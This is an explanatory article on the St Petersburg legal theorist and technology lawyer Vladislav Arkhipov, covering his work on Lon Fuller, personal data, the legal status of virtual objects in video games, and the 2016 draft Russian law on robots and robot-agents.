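# Vladislav Arkhipov: legal theorist and technology lawyer in St Petersburg

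## Who is Vladislav Arkhipov, and how did he come to work in both legal theory and technology law?

Vladislav Arkhipov is a Russian legal theorist who also practises technology law. He is a professor at St Petersburg State University, where he heads the Department of Theory and History of State and Law, and he is counsel at the St Petersburg office of the law firm Denuo. Readers interested in the law of robots and AI usually know him for a bill on robotics that he and Victor Naumov, a senior colleague at his previous firm, drafted in 2016 for the company Grishin Robotics. Any such bill raises the question of legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Companies have it as well as people, so lawmakers already grant it to some things that are not human.

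### Fuller, Hart and the St Petersburg school

Arkhipov entered the university's law faculty in 2001, as he recalled in *Нашей практике не хватает связи с теорией* ("Our practice lacks a connection with theory"), a 2025 interview with the law journal *Zakon*. The later dates come from *Vladislav Arkhipov*, the firm Denuo's own biography of him. He earned a bachelor's degree in 2005 and a master's in 2007. In 2009 he earned the degree of Candidate of legal sciences, the first Russian research degree in law and roughly equivalent to a PhD. In 2020 he earned the higher degree of Doctor of legal sciences, which requires a second, larger dissertation. He had taught in the department since 2010 and became its head in 2019. He became a professor in 2022.

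As a student, Arkhipov focused on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1902–1978). He wrote his candidate dissertation, "Lon L. Fuller's Concept of Law", under Igor Kozlikhin, who works mainly on foreign theories of law and the state. By then he had been studying Fuller for some years. His articles on Fuller date back to 2004, according to the publication list in *Семантические пределы права в условиях медиального поворота* (2019), a draft of his doctoral dissertation. In 2005 the university gave him a young scholars' prize for a paper interpreting Fuller through the late philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein. He also translated Fuller's *Anatomy of the Law* into Russian.

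Fuller described law as the enterprise of bringing people's conduct under the guidance of general rules. An enterprise is something people do for a purpose and can do well or badly. Arkhipov compares it to a ship whose crew wants to get somewhere. The general rule is in command, and everyone's task is to keep the ship afloat and moving. He told *Zakon* that each state builds its ship a little differently, but the ships run on common principles, which is why lawyers from different countries can understand one another.

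In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Fuller set out what law requires of those who make and apply it. Lawmakers must publish general rules that apply to future conduct. The rules must be clear, consistent and stable enough to follow, and must require only what people can do. Officials must apply the rules as announced. Fuller held that a ruler who fails completely at any of these tasks has made no law at all, rather than bad law. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher who was his chief opponent, replied that these are principles of efficient craftsmanship, not morality, since a competent poisoner follows such principles too.

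Another part of Hart and Fuller's dispute bears more directly on technology. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. Hart said that a car falls within the core of the word's meaning, while roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor fall in its penumbra, where the word alone does not settle whether the rule applies. Fuller replied that nobody can tell core from penumbra without first asking what the rule is for. Hart had found his best examples of penumbra in primitive law and international law, but Arkhipov, who adopted the term in the dissertation draft, argued that it now consists mostly of people's dealings in virtual space. His doctorate developed this into a theory of where applying a legal text to something virtual becomes absurd, which he also set out in an article, *The effect of legal norms in the digital media space* (2019).

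Arkhipov counts himself a member of the St Petersburg school, whose theorists treat law as communication between people and draw on philosophy and sociology. One of his teachers, Andrei Polyakov, developed his theory partly in opposition to Leon Petrażycki, who taught at the same university before the Revolution. Petrażycki held that law exists in the individual mind, wherever a person experiences a right or a duty, so even a contract with an imaginary partner falls within the legal sphere. Polyakov argues that law exists only where two subjects recognise each other's dignity as equals, and that the norms giving one a claim and the other a duty follow from that recognition.

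Arkhipov thinks some theorists define law too narrowly when they treat it as a modern Western European invention centred on human rights. Historians readily speak of the law of Hammurabi or of ancient Greece, even though those societies had slavery. Using Polyakov's principle, he can say that unequal societies had law within groups whose members treated one another as equals. A weakness of the theory is that "recognition" may mean either what people in fact accept or a value they ought to honour, and a rule can meet one of these standards but not the other.

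The approach also centres on the legal subject. Arkhipov holds that even a person's notion of "I" comes from talking with others in a society, and he regards this as central to what lawyers mean by a subject. He also advised Tikhonova's doctoral dissertation in this tradition, *Communicative Theory of Law in the Digital Age* (2024).

### From the reading room to the law firm

Arkhipov did not seem headed for a commercial law firm. He told *Zakon* that by the first year of his master's course, his fellow students all had jobs, while he sat in the library, mostly in the reading room for foreign literature. Some friends thought he would never have an ordinary job and would become a kind of Socrates, troubling the young with philosophical talk. He took a job mainly to prove to himself that he could.

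In 2007 he joined Egorov, Puginsky, Afanasiev and Partners as a trainee. He became an attorney the next year and stayed until 2013. Meanwhile he had developed a passion for virtual worlds and games, on which he would write a good deal, and his practice moved towards the same subjects. From 2014 to 2023 he was counsel in the intellectual property, information technology and telecommunications group at the international firm Dentons. In the dissertation draft he thanks Naumov as his mentor in that field. He has been at Denuo since 2023. Older directory pages, such as Legal 500's *Vladislav Arkhipov*, which carries text that Dentons supplied, still list him at Dentons.

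Arkhipov himself questions whether legal theory helps his practice or whether someone with his history merely wants it to. His impression is that about 80 per cent of legal work needs no theory. Most disputes depend on facts that somebody has to prove, or on a text that can be understood through the ordinary rules of interpretation. When he fought the city's transport committee over a parking payment, he didn't need the philosophy of law. Even there he saw a small role for it, since a court may have to judge whether a breach is too trivial to matter.

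Existing practice has no answer for the remaining cases. He says that about ten years ago, a lawyer in a dispute between a user and a digital platform needed theory because no special rules existed. Another example is jurisdiction, since Russia, the European Union, the United States and China have all been extending their reach over companies abroad. First-year students learn where a statute applies and to whom, then forget it. Legislators now treat a foreign company as if it were active on their territory, and somebody has to work out how far that legal fiction goes. Disputes over autopilots raise the question of who the legal subject is.

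He gives a further reason from his work on bills, which is that whoever writes a rule is modelling a relationship between people and must keep choosing between values. Those choices rest on some theory, whether or not the drafter has examined it. With new technology, he finds that the theorist's job is often just to recall that the parties are still people communicating by some new means. His test for a claim from the philosophy of law is to translate it into legal doctrine, translate the doctrine into the terms of a particular case, and see whether anything follows.

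The evidence that this works is mostly his own testimony. His most specific statement, in the dissertation draft, is that he used the method behind his thesis at Dentons to prepare legal positions on digital content where legislation did not directly settle the question.

### What the practice consists of

Denuo lists a few examples of his work, mostly without naming the client. He advised a foreign game company, before it released a game, on whether Russian law would allow the game's content, and another company on its system of contracts with e-sports players. For the International Age Rating Coalition, which deals with age ratings for digital games and apps, he worked on an automated rating system that would fit Russian legislation. Such a system turns a statute's words about violence, for example, into questions with definite answers, so that a developer in another country can fill in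 a form and get a usable result. The Dentons text at Legal 500 also lists website blocking and court disputes between users and internet companies.

Personal data takes up much of the rest. Denuo mentions a pharmaceutical company that needed to run an internal investigation without breaking Russian data law, and a non-profit organisation that had to meet the localisation requirement, under which a company holding data about Russian citizens must keep it on servers in Russia. Arkhipov described localisation as a growing worry for game companies in *2020 results*, a WN Hub interview for the games industry. Amendments at the end of 2019 set fines of up to 6 million roubles for a first violation and up to 18 million for a repeated one, and the authorities imposed the first of these fines in February 2020.

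### Why open data is not free data

Arkhipov argues that Russian legislation and emerging court practice treat personal data on open web pages as information with restricted access, which others may use but not distribute. Most people assume that anything a person posts openly is free for anyone to take. He made this argument to law students at the International Youth Legal Forum, in a talk that St Petersburg University reported.

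The answer then depends on what "distribute" and "use" mean. To distribute information is to communicate it to the public. A friend who reposts a friends-only post for everybody has distributed it, probably unlawfully if the author did not consent. The legislation has no strict definition of "use", but lawyers most often take it to mean considering the information when forming an opinion or making a decision. So an employer may look at a job seeker's public page and take it into account, but generally should not copy the page, print it or show it to colleagues, since the courts would regard that as distribution.

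This reading has the merit of looking at what a person does with information instead of where they found it. But it is awkward for the many companies where several people make a hiring decision together, because each of them may look at the page but none may show it to the others. A case that Arkhipov told WN Hub to watch raised a similar problem for the idea of open data. The company Double had collected open data from users of VKontakte, the Russian social network, without the network's knowledge, so that banks could assess the users' creditworthiness. A bank that weighs such data is using it in Arkhipov's sense, but the company that collects it for the bank is passing it on.

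Arkhipov supported the argument with case law from the European Court of Human Rights, which ties personal data to privacy and a person's psychological integrity. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, so for newer disputes the argument has to rely on Russian statutes and court practice.

Arkhipov and Naumov (2016) addressed the prior question of what counts as personal data. Their paper, *The legal definition of personal data in the regulatory environment*, placed the Russian definition "between formal certainty and technological development". Companies need to know in advance which of their records the law covers, but a record that identifies nobody today may identify someone once it can be matched against another database. In 2018 Arkhipov published an article, subtitled "there is nothing more practical than a good theory", on whether personal data belongs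 among the intangible goods that civil law protects.

### Public roles

Arkhipov also sits on an advisory council of Roskomnadzor, the Federal Service for Supervision of Communications, Information Technology and Mass Media. The agency blocks websites in Russia and is also the country's data-protection authority, the role that Digital Law Journal's *Vladislav Arkhipov* mentions when describing his seat. His clients have to meet this regulator's requirements. According to Legal 500, he has been a member of the council since 2014 and formerly chaired a working group. He also belongs to a commission on AI ethics.

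He has directed the university's Centre for Research on Information Security and Digital Transformation since 2023, and he runs a master's programme in information law and data protection. St Petersburg University (2020) reported that he won an award that year for the best teacher of digital law, and he and Naumov had shared a city government prize in 2018 for an online course on internet regulation.

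University lawyers also advised on GosTech, a Russian platform for building federal information systems. Arkhipov worked with the groups for science and sport, but in St Petersburg University's *Vladislav Arkhipov* he said that he only gave expert advice on certain issues and that colleagues did much of the work. The project raised old questions about who is acting on a digital platform, whether the act has legal effect, and what legal force an electronic signature has. Because a computer terminal is not the person using it, online identification always rests on a legal presumption or fiction. He wants developers to bring in a lawyer when they first sketch a service, while they can still change how it works, though he admits that not all of them like the cost. He said that artificial intelligence and distributed ledgers interested him a great deal, but that the most pressing problems in practice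 were almost always the old ones.

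## What did he argue about virtual property and video games?

In July 2016 a district court in Russia's Tyumen region ordered the blocking of a website that explained how to make dynamite in the video game Minecraft by mixing sand with coal. An employee of Roskomnadzor, which had to carry out the order, later told the magazine *The Village* that blocking Minecraft was out of the question. The agency asked prosecutors to seek a review, and the ruling was overturned. In a similar case in 2012, the Federal Drug Control Service blocked a forum for the online game Eve Online because players were discussing drugs that their characters took.

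*Reinventing “Magic Circle” in the Age of Internet Government Control* (Arkhipov, 2020) begins with these two cases. Most people would call both decisions absurd, but explaining why is harder. The game setting alone doesn't explain it, because games can contain real material. In 2020 Reporters Without Borders opened a library of real texts inside Minecraft. Arkhipov calls the texts extremist and thinks the law plainly covers them, though the organisation presented the library as a refuge for press freedom. Being fictional isn't enough either, since a game about invented drugs could become a way of promoting real ones.

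He had been writing about games for some years by then. His 2019 article on legal norms in digital media cites his 2014 piece on virtual property and the growth of the games industry, and his 2015 piece on what jurisprudence and game design have in common. In *B2B*, a column for a conference section of The Moscow Times, he explained that games interest a lawyer because they bring together many of the legal problems of the digital world. For example, he thought success in game design depends mostly on finding new rules, but rules are ideas, which copyright does not protect. Dozens of clones of the mobile game Flappy Bird appeared within days. He suggested that designers look for ideas that nobody can copy without also copying their form. An American judge had found in 2012 that this was true of the pieces in Tetris.

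Legal scholars abroad took up virtual worlds in the early 2000s and had largely dropped them by the 2010s. In the preface to the dissertation draft, Arkhipov says that the games industry had shown little interest and that the scholars had treated the question as a peculiarity of multiplayer games. He thought it was much wider, and arose wherever somebody has to decide whether a rule written for serious and real things covers something that is neither. For example, a robber may get money by threatening someone with a toy pistol, a historical re-enactor may wear a Nazi uniform, and a villain in a comic may say things that would be criminal if the author said them.

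### Why the magic circle gives lawyers no clear line

The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga wrote in *Homo Ludens* (1938) that play happens in a place set apart from ordinary life, with its own rules. His examples included the tennis court, the chessboard, the magic circle and the court of justice. Game scholars later used "magic circle" for the boundary of play in general. Some have since rejected the idea, including Mia Consalvo, who argued in 2009 that people move in and out of digital games while getting on with the rest of their lives, so there is no stable boundary.

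Arkhipov largely accepts that games mix the virtual and the real, but he thinks this description is not enough for lawyers, because nobody could know in advance which rules apply. Separating the two by place does not work either, because players bring in real money from outside, and the law still applies on a football pitch when one player deliberately injures another.

Two American lawyers had already tried to turn the metaphor into a legal test. Benjamin Duranske proposed in 2008 that real law should apply to an act in a virtual world if the user understood, or should have understood, that it would have real-world consequences. Arkhipov objects that this is a test of liability. Lawyers ask what people foresaw when deciding whether they acted intentionally or negligently, but by then they have already assumed that the law applies. Law also covers many questions besides liability, such as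 who owns something or whether a website may stay online.

Joshua Fairfield's 2009 test depends on consent. Fairfield held that the players, their actions and even the digital objects are all real, so the useful question is whether an act falls within what the parties agreed to. A user agreement may let the game company delete a player's sword, for example, while a theft by another player may go beyond anything the owner accepted. Arkhipov finds the test good for private disputes but weak where the public has an interest. If a realistic game contains a working recipe for explosives, the state can demand the recipe's removal even if the company and all its players are happy with it.

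Even if the state is also a party, and gives or refuses its consent through legislation, somebody still has to work out what the legislation means. Arkhipov varies the example so that the recipe is ancient and its ingredients can no longer be found. Most people would say that a ban on explosives recipes was not meant for this one, but the statute doesn't address such cases, so the lawyer still faces the original question.

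So he recast the problem as one of interpretation, using a passage from Fuller's *Anatomy of the Law*. Fuller imagined a man who kills his virtuous father and asks for a reward for sending him to heaven. He also imagined an embezzler who argues that the constitution promises the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and that the money made him very happy. No statute rules these arguments out. Fuller argued that any sane judge would reject them, and that law depends on this shared common sense because it would otherwise have to spell out everything. Arkhipov's modern equivalent is a court that convicts a player of murder for killing another player's character. He wanted to explain what common sense consists of in such cases, and he called the boundary it draws the semantic limits of law.

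### The criteria of reality and seriousness

His solution was to look at the particular object people are dealing with, rather than classify places, people or relationships. He argues that relationships between players are always real, because the players are, and that a lawyer should instead check the object against two criteria.

Under the criterion of reality, the lawyer takes the central meaning of the words in the statute and compares what the virtual object does with what the thing in the statute does. Everything in a virtual world is in some sense made up, so the lawyer has to compare function and effects on life outside the game, not appearance. Arkhipov borrows Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance to argue that a virtual object need not share the structure of a physical one to belong with it, but must be usable in a way that matters for the same legal purpose.

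The criterion of seriousness comes from sociology. Talcott Parsons, an American sociologist of the mid-twentieth century, divided society into subsystems, each with its own medium of exchange, such as money in the economy and power in politics. He called these "generalized symbolic media". People can convert one medium into another, as when someone uses money to gain power. Seth Abrutyn later moved the idea from whole systems to individuals and groups and extended it to ten areas of life, including kinship, whose medium is loyalty. He also added the "external referent of value", the specific object that carries a medium, such as a banknote or a badge of office.

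Arkhipov calls an object serious if people can convert its value into money, power, influence or something similar. A player caring about it is not enough. He defends the word "seriousness", though it sounds like a state of mind, because game scholars already contrast the serious with the playful.

Applying the law to an object is common sense if the object meets both criteria and absurd if it meets neither. If it meets only one, the case falls into what Hart called the penumbra, and a court has to weigh the competing values. Arkhipov is not quite consistent here. In the 2020 article he writes that applying law to something without convertible value is absurd and therefore unacceptable, but in the next section he calls it only potentially absurd, depending on the criterion of reality. The later version fits the rest of his argument better.

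### From a dynamite recipe to game gold

The 2019 article applies the whole procedure to the Minecraft case. A lawyer first suspects that something has gone wrong, then identifies the relevant object, here the recipe, and finds the central meaning of the rule. Anti-terrorism rules that mention explosives are about things that can really explode. Nobody can cause a real explosion by following the Minecraft recipe, so it fails the criterion of reality.

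That does not settle the matter, because a game with a harmless recipe might still be used to spread terrorist ideas. The lawyer therefore also has to consider whether the recipe has convertible value. Arkhipov proposes testing this with a thought experiment, ideally supported by empirical data. In the Minecraft case he offers no data and assumes that the recipe has no such value. By his test, neither criterion is met, so the court's reading was absurd.

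The last step is to put the conclusion into words a judge will accept. A Russian court is unlikely to be persuaded by "generalized symbolic media", but judges do sometimes call an interpretation absurd. When Arkhipov searched a Russian legal database in September 2018, he found 649 documents containing the word "absurd" or its derivatives and 488 that mentioned common sense. Neither courts nor scholars had worked out a general standard for applying these terms.

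A game item that players sell for real money can meet the criteria of both seriousness and reality. It is serious because it has monetary value, and it meets the criterion of reality because it works like property once people have an established practice of trading it. It is therefore not absurd to consider applying property law to it. Gold that a player earns by completing quests in a single-player game stays outside the law. The player may be able to buy a better sword with it, but only from characters in the program, and nobody else will give anything for it.

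A game can also meet one criterion without meeting another. The US Army made America's Army, an otherwise ordinary shooting game, to promote military service and recruit soldiers. Nobody dies when a character is shot, but Arkhipov regards the game as an obvious carrier of political power. A lawyer who considered only whether the guns really work would miss this, so the game is Arkhipov's best example of why he needs the criterion of seriousness.

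### Does convertibility decide too much?

The difficulty is that a great many things can be converted into something of value. A joke can bring its author influence, and a popular Minecraft guide can earn advertising money. If the relevant object in the Tyumen case were the website rather than the recipe, it might well count as serious, and the ruling would be doubtful rather than absurd. Arkhipov tells lawyers to identify the right object, but much of the answer depends on that choice, and they can't make it using his criteria alone.

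He narrowed the idea somewhat in another 2019 article, on computer games and the magic circle. According to Astemir Pagov's *Virtual Space and In-Game Property* (2025), Arkhipov argued there that scholars had worked out only money and political power clearly enough to use. That makes the test easier to apply, but it leaves the status of influence, loyalty and the rest uncertain.

Arkhipov's convertibility test also gives little weight to what players want. If a company bans the sale of items but some players sell them anyway, the items have a price, so under his test property law could apply to them for every player. The economist Edward Castronova had observed in 2004 that real-money trade breaks the illusion that it is all a game, and he wanted the law to protect games that offer an alternative to the real world. Arkhipov uses this observation to show where law may apply, but says less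 about how a community might keep its game separate from the real world.

The judgment falls first to a lawyer whose training in a particular legal system gives them a sense that something is wrong. But the judge in the Tyumen region had the same kind of training and ordered the site blocked. The method can still help another lawyer explain the mistake on appeal. Arkhipov calls for sociological evidence and, in some cases, experts from other fields, which would make the judgment less personal, but his own worked example includes neither.

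He also wanted legislators to use the test. In the 2019 article he applied it to robots, three years after helping to draft a bill about them. He wrote that rules on liability for what robots do were timely because convertible values were already at stake, but that rules on the legal personality of "smart robots" were not timely and the question was fit only for theoretical modelling. He suggested adding seriousness to Fuller's eight requirements of law.

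### Are game items property?

Passing Arkhipov's test only shows that it is reasonable to ask whether property law applies. Russian lawyers have given several answers. Alexander Saveliev argued in 2014 that game items should count as "other property", a residual category in the Civil Code, because they have economic value and people trade them. He was more doubtful about full ownership, because a player who owned virtual land could reach it only through someone else's software, and the software's owner might refuse access.

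At the other extreme, Andryushchenko argued in *Virtual Internet Relations* that law should not regulate relations that exist purely inside virtual worlds. Arkhipov's approach lies between the two. He agrees that some things belong wholly to the game, but because they lack function and value outside it, and a change in how people use them can bring them within the law.

Russian courts have mostly rejected players' claims on another ground, Article 1062 of the Civil Code, under which courts generally do not protect claims arising from games and bets. *Computer Games vs Law* (Vasiliev, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2023) describes the case of a player, Bulanov, who sued the company Mail.Ru for a million roubles and the restoration of full access to a game. The company had restricted his account for using a black market, among other things. Although players could exchange the game's currency for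 real money, the Moscow City Court dismissed the claim in 2019 and gave priority to the rules of the game.

Courts took the opposite approach in tax cases. In *Computer Games in Legal Research* (2023), Arkhipov and the same three co-authors note that commercial courts treated the sale of virtual items as a paid service for value added tax, over a game company's objections. A sale could therefore be taxed even though courts treated the buyer's complaint about it as just part of a game. Arkhipov's test would at least require a court to explain why it treated the two differently.

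However, the co-authors did not ask for game items to become property. They thought the Civil Code's provision on digital rights settled the question for the time being, because it covers only rights that a statute expressly names. No statute names game items, and the provision's drafters had grouped them with loyalty-card bonuses as "secondary or dangerous". The co-authors added that recognising the items as property could make life much harder for Russian game companies without any obvious benefit, at least until games make wide use of non-fungible tokens, which are unique digital records of ownership.

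This distinction between what the law can do and what it should do is sensible, but it leaves players with little, and the sums are no longer trivial. Pagov reports that the market in "skins", the decorative items in Counter-Strike 2, passed $4.3 billion in March 2025.

Pagov, who is at the same university and thanks Arkhipov for comments, considers Arkhipov's test useful only for interdisciplinary analysis and proposes another, limited to trade in game items. Pagov would apply real law where a player grossly breaks the rules to get rich without effort or permitted trades. The item must also have monetary value beyond a narrow circle of people, and the developer must have upset the balance of interests by banning trade purely for its own profit. This test gives a court more definite criteria but still relies on Arkhipov's account of convertible value. It would not help with the dynamite recipe,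 which involved no trade. Russian scholars have not settled on an answer, and Aliev, Pyatkov and Kholodenko (2026) have since published another legal model for multiplayer games.

Some things in games matter to people for reasons other than money, and an avatar, the figure that represents a player, is the clearest case. *Computer Games in Legal Research* starts from the idea that an interface can be an extension of a person's body, and that people use avatars to express who they are. If so, part of an avatar might come under the personal rights that protect things like a name or reputation, and information attached to it might be personal data. The paper offers this as a hypothesis that is far from fully worked out. The hypothesis also fits awkwardly with convertibility, since an avatar that nobody would buy may still be closely tied to its owner's identity. Nagorny (2026), a district prosecutor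 in Ulyanovsk, was still trying to resolve the uncertain status of avatars in civil law.

### The video-game bill

The 2023 papers came out of a state-funded project to find a legal model for the games industry. Vasiliev and colleagues contrasted two approaches. One treats games as harmful and permits only what the state has approved. The paper's examples were China and South Korea, because of their limits on playing time and spending. The other approach permits everything that the law does not specifically forbid. Vasiliev and colleagues leaned towards the second, and called on lawyers to drop their superficial and sceptical attitude to games.

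The companion paper is more cautious. It describes games as a neutral medium that can carry any message, but adds that officials who apply the law to game content must consider Russia's National Security Strategy, which gives priority to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". This requirement doesn't come from either of Arkhipov's criteria, and a game might conflict with the strategy even if it contains nothing that works like a real drug or weapon.

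On 12 December 2024 a group of Russian legislators introduced bill No. 795581-8, on the development and distribution of video games. Lukyanov and Buzova (2025) found that about half its provisions were meant to protect people from the psychological effects of games. Distributors would have to label certain content whatever the player's age, and experts could examine a game to check its label. The list of content is open-ended and includes anything that could cause fear, horror or panic. Lukyanov and Buzova point out that people may be afraid of the dark, animals or closed spaces, all of which are common in games, so distributors might end up labelling nearly everything. In an open-world game, much of what a player experiences also depends on what other players do.

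Arkhipov took part in a meeting of the State Duma's working group on the bill in February 2025, and later spoke at a round table held by Roskomnadzor. According to St Petersburg University (2025), he warned against excessive criticism of games and asked the participants to consider each type of game separately. He argued that regulators should not judge a retro game by the same standard as one made in the last ten years, and should remember that many games began as "non-serious" works of art. He thought social media could be considerably more dangerous for young people than a single-player game with a story.

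These are mostly arguments about proportion, and his theory may explain why he needed them. The criterion of reality works well against a court that mistakes a pretend explosive for a real one. It is much less useful against a law about frightening images, because an imaginary monster in a game can cause real fear, just as one in a film can.

The round table proposed changes for the bill's second reading, including clearer requirements for the experts and rules against conflicts of interest. One proposal was that anyone who assesses a game's plot should also have experience of making games. The bill was still before the State Duma when Lukyanov and Buzova published their analysis later in 2025.

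## How did he come to draft a law on robots, and what did it propose?

Arkhipov came to robots through the same legal practice that had led him to games. The technology group that Victor Naumov led at Dentons advised clients on existing law and also wrote proposals for fields that had hardly any. These fields included the Internet of Things (everyday devices that exchange data over a network), 3D printing and virtual worlds (Dentons, 2017). The Internet of Things was the closest to robotics, and in 2016 Arkhipov, Naumov and two colleagues published an "open concept" for regulating it. In his slides on the subject, Naumov raised questions that also apply to robots, such as who is responsible for a device after somebody has tampered with it (Dentons, 2018).

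In December 2016 Arkhipov and Naumov drafted a law on robotics for Grishin Robotics, an investment fund. Its founder, Dmitry Grishin, was also chairman of Mail.ru Group, the internet company in the Bulanov case. Grishin presented the idea to the press himself. Kremlyov and Vimyatnina report in *Legal aspects in the legislation of robotics* that he compared robots both to animals, which act independently, and to companies, which are a "special legal design". He also invoked Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

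Press accounts of the "Grishin law" differ somewhat from the text the two lawyers later published. EWDN's *From EU to Russia, lawmakers call for robot legislation* lists four situations that Grishin's proposal would treat as crimes, including building a robot to commit an offence and switching off the software that stops it from harming people. The published draft amends only the Civil Code, so it creates no crimes.

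### Why they wanted the law to come early

Arkhipov and Naumov (2017) printed the whole draft, with their reasons for writing it, in *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context*. They thought Russia was seriously behind in robotics and the law was behind almost everywhere. States had been slow to legislate for cars and aircraft, and had dealt with the internet by adding "patches", despite more than fifteen years of mass use. In their view, technology was developing exponentially, while a new branch of legislation needed slow discussion among several professions.

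A robotic arm had already killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, and a Tesla on autopilot had since crashed and killed its driver. The two lawyers feared that if legislators waited until such cases were common, it would be too late to regulate.

They suggested two signs that a technology needs systematic rules: disputes about it could become widespread, and the devices are leaving specialised settings. A complex computer-controlled machine tool may differ little from a robot, but factory walls and existing rules keep it apart from the public, while a robot on a pavement encounters people who never agreed to work beside it.

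Arkhipov and Naumov also believed that lawyers had a head start, because they had already been through the hardest stage of analysing law and technology together while working on internet regulation. Citing the American scholar Ryan Calo, they said the main difference between robots and the internet is that robots combine data processing with the ability to do physical harm. Experience with the internet helps with data processing, but for physical harm the draft had to rely on much older rules about dangerous property.

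They deliberately began with a simplified model. The bill would amend the Civil Code and give people a specific proposal to debate. After that debate, a special law on robotics would follow, along with changes to administrative and information law.

### How a robot becomes a party to a contract

The draft defines a robot as a device that can act, determine its own actions and assess their consequences, using information from its surroundings and without full human control. By default a robot is property. The Civil Code applies its general property rules to animals unless the law provides otherwise, and the draft adds a nearly identical sentence about robots right after that provision. The draft also forbids anyone who builds, services or operates a civilian robot from including functions knowingly intended to harm people or break the law.

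Under the draft, a manufacturer may choose to enter a robot model, rather than each individual machine, in a state register of robot-agents, much as the state might approve a type of car. The owner of a particular robot of that model then publicly declares that the robot has begun to operate as a robot-agent. From that moment the robot has legal capacity, so it can make contracts in its own name, and it is liable for its debts with its own separate property.

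The two lawyers drew this from company law. A company has no mind or body, but the law lets it own a building and owe money. They had in mind the fiction theory of legal entities, under which a company is "a phenomenon created by the legal order". If so, legislators can create another kind of legal entity when they find it useful.

A company's shareholders take its most important decisions, and the draft applies the rules on a company's highest governing body, by analogy, to the person who controls the robot-agent. This is normally its holder, meaning whoever uses it as owner, tenant or on some other legal ground. The holder governs the robot-agent by changing its software settings, rather than by passing resolutions as shareholders do. The holder may not alter the registered model, and anyone who does so must suspend the robot until the register is updated.

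A robot-agent would have narrower legal capacity than an ordinary company. It could take part only in the kinds of activity that the authorised state body allowed, and the government would be that body until parliament passed a special law. The robot-agent could look after its own interests in everyday dealings, but only a person or company that owned it could represent it in court.

Every robot-agent would also need an emergency function for legal conflicts that it could not resolve. A customer could activate the function if, for example, the robot kept repeating a mistaken demand. This would suspend their legal relationship until the robot's human or corporate owner or holder stepped in. A customer who used the function without good reason would have to pay for any resulting losses.

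The draft would also let one robot-agent be the holder of another. Because this could make it unclear which person or company is behind a robot-agent, the draft names the last one whose position is beyond doubt. Industry bodies could write codes of conduct that bind the robot-agents themselves, and enforce them by changing the robots' software.

In their article, Arkhipov and Naumov describe a fuller bill than the one they print. Their summary includes separate categories for household, medical and transport robots, and principles on who may access a robot's information systems. The printed text contains neither, and leaves much else to future legislation on robotics.

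### Who pays for the part, and who pays the pedestrian?

Suppose a courier company owns a delivery robot and uses it itself, so the company is both owner and holder. The model is in the register, the company has made its declaration, and the government allows robot-agents to buy spare parts. The company has put 20,000 roubles at the robot's disposal. The robot orders a wheel for 30,000 roubles, receives it and does not pay.

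If the robot ordered the wheel in its own name, the debt is the robot's. The seller can claim the 20,000 roubles, but the company is liable only up to the value of the property it handed over. The seller therefore loses 10,000 roubles, just as a supplier may lose money when a small company fails.

If the robot was instead acting as the company's representative, the company is the buyer and owes all 30,000 roubles. The draft allows a robot to represent a company when the company has announced this publicly and put an electronically signed record in the robot's information system. The company must let sellers see what authority the robot has before they deal with it. Without such an authorisation, the draft presumes that the robot acts for itself, so a seller who doesn't check bears more of the risk.

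The company can also pass the liability on to whoever developed, manufactured or serviced the robot if it proves that their actions caused the failure to pay. That party is then liable regardless of fault. A seller might, for example, recover the money from the developer of a faulty payment system. The draft has no rule on whether the limit of 20,000 roubles would still apply.

If the robot knocks down a pedestrian on its way to the next customer, the draft treats it as property again. A robot is a source of increased danger, the Russian legal category that includes cars, if its design or software makes harm more likely because humans cannot fully control it. The holder is then liable without proof of fault. The company would have to compensate the pedestrian from its own funds, and the 20,000 roubles would be irrelevant. If it had rented the robot out, the tenant would normally pay as holder.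 Here too, the company or tenant could avoid liability by proving that the developer, manufacturer or service firm was responsible.

The pedestrian is therefore in a much better position than the seller. This makes sense, because the seller chose to deal with a robot and could have asked for payment in advance, while the pedestrian had no choice. But a court would first have to find that this particular robot made harm more likely. Incomplete human control would not be enough to show this, because it is part of the definition of every robot. If the court thought a slow pavement robot harmless enough, the ordinary rules would apply, and the defendant could avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault.

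If the model is unregistered, the law treats the robot's actions as those of its holder. The courier company is the buyer of the wheel and owes the full price. It is also liable to the pedestrian if the robot is a source of increased danger. The special provision for shifting liability to the developer no longer applies, so the company would have to pay and then pursue the developer under ordinary law. The rule on unregistered robots appears, through a drafting error, in a chapter that does not apply to them according to its next paragraph. The result would probably be the same without the rule, since an unregistered robot is simply property.

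Finally, suppose a purchasing program on the company's server ordered the wheel. The draft excludes programs that are not part of a separate device designed to perform physical actions autonomously, even if they can act and assess consequences as a robot does. The program therefore cannot be a robot-agent, and the company owes the full price. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis (2018), in *Может ли робот быть субъектом права?* ("Can a robot be a subject of law?"), note that the official commentary to a 2005 United Nations convention leads to the same result, because it attributes a computer's operations to the person on whose behalf it is used. A program on a server could not run anyone over, but if it were steering the delivery robot, it would arguably be part of that robot's information system, and the rules on robots would apply.

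Limiting the draft to physical devices is easy to justify for injuries, because only a device can hit someone. It is harder to justify for contracts, because a program can place as many orders as a robot can, and a purchase costs the same whichever of them makes it. Yet the draft would give legal capacity to a machine on wheels but not to an AI agent that does all its business online.

The draft is also unclear about who owns the robot's separate property. One article describes the robot as having property of its own, but another limits the owner's and holder's liability to property that they own and have transferred to the robot's possession or use. In the example, this would matter a good deal if the courier company went bankrupt and its other creditors wanted the 20,000 roubles. The draft also sets no minimum for this property, so an owner could give a robot-agent very little and leave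 the people who traded with it to bear the losses, unless the government used its power to impose further requirements.

### Does a legal person need a will?

Lawyers usually object to legal personality for machines on the ground that a machine wants nothing. Valery Zorkin, the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court, has argued that legal doctrine always connected the subject of law with will and interest, and that without them AI cannot be a subject of any kind. Sergei Sarbash also linked legal personality to will and interest. He wrote in a 2018 book by Arkhipov and others that civil law will have a new subject if robots ever have free will and interests of their own.

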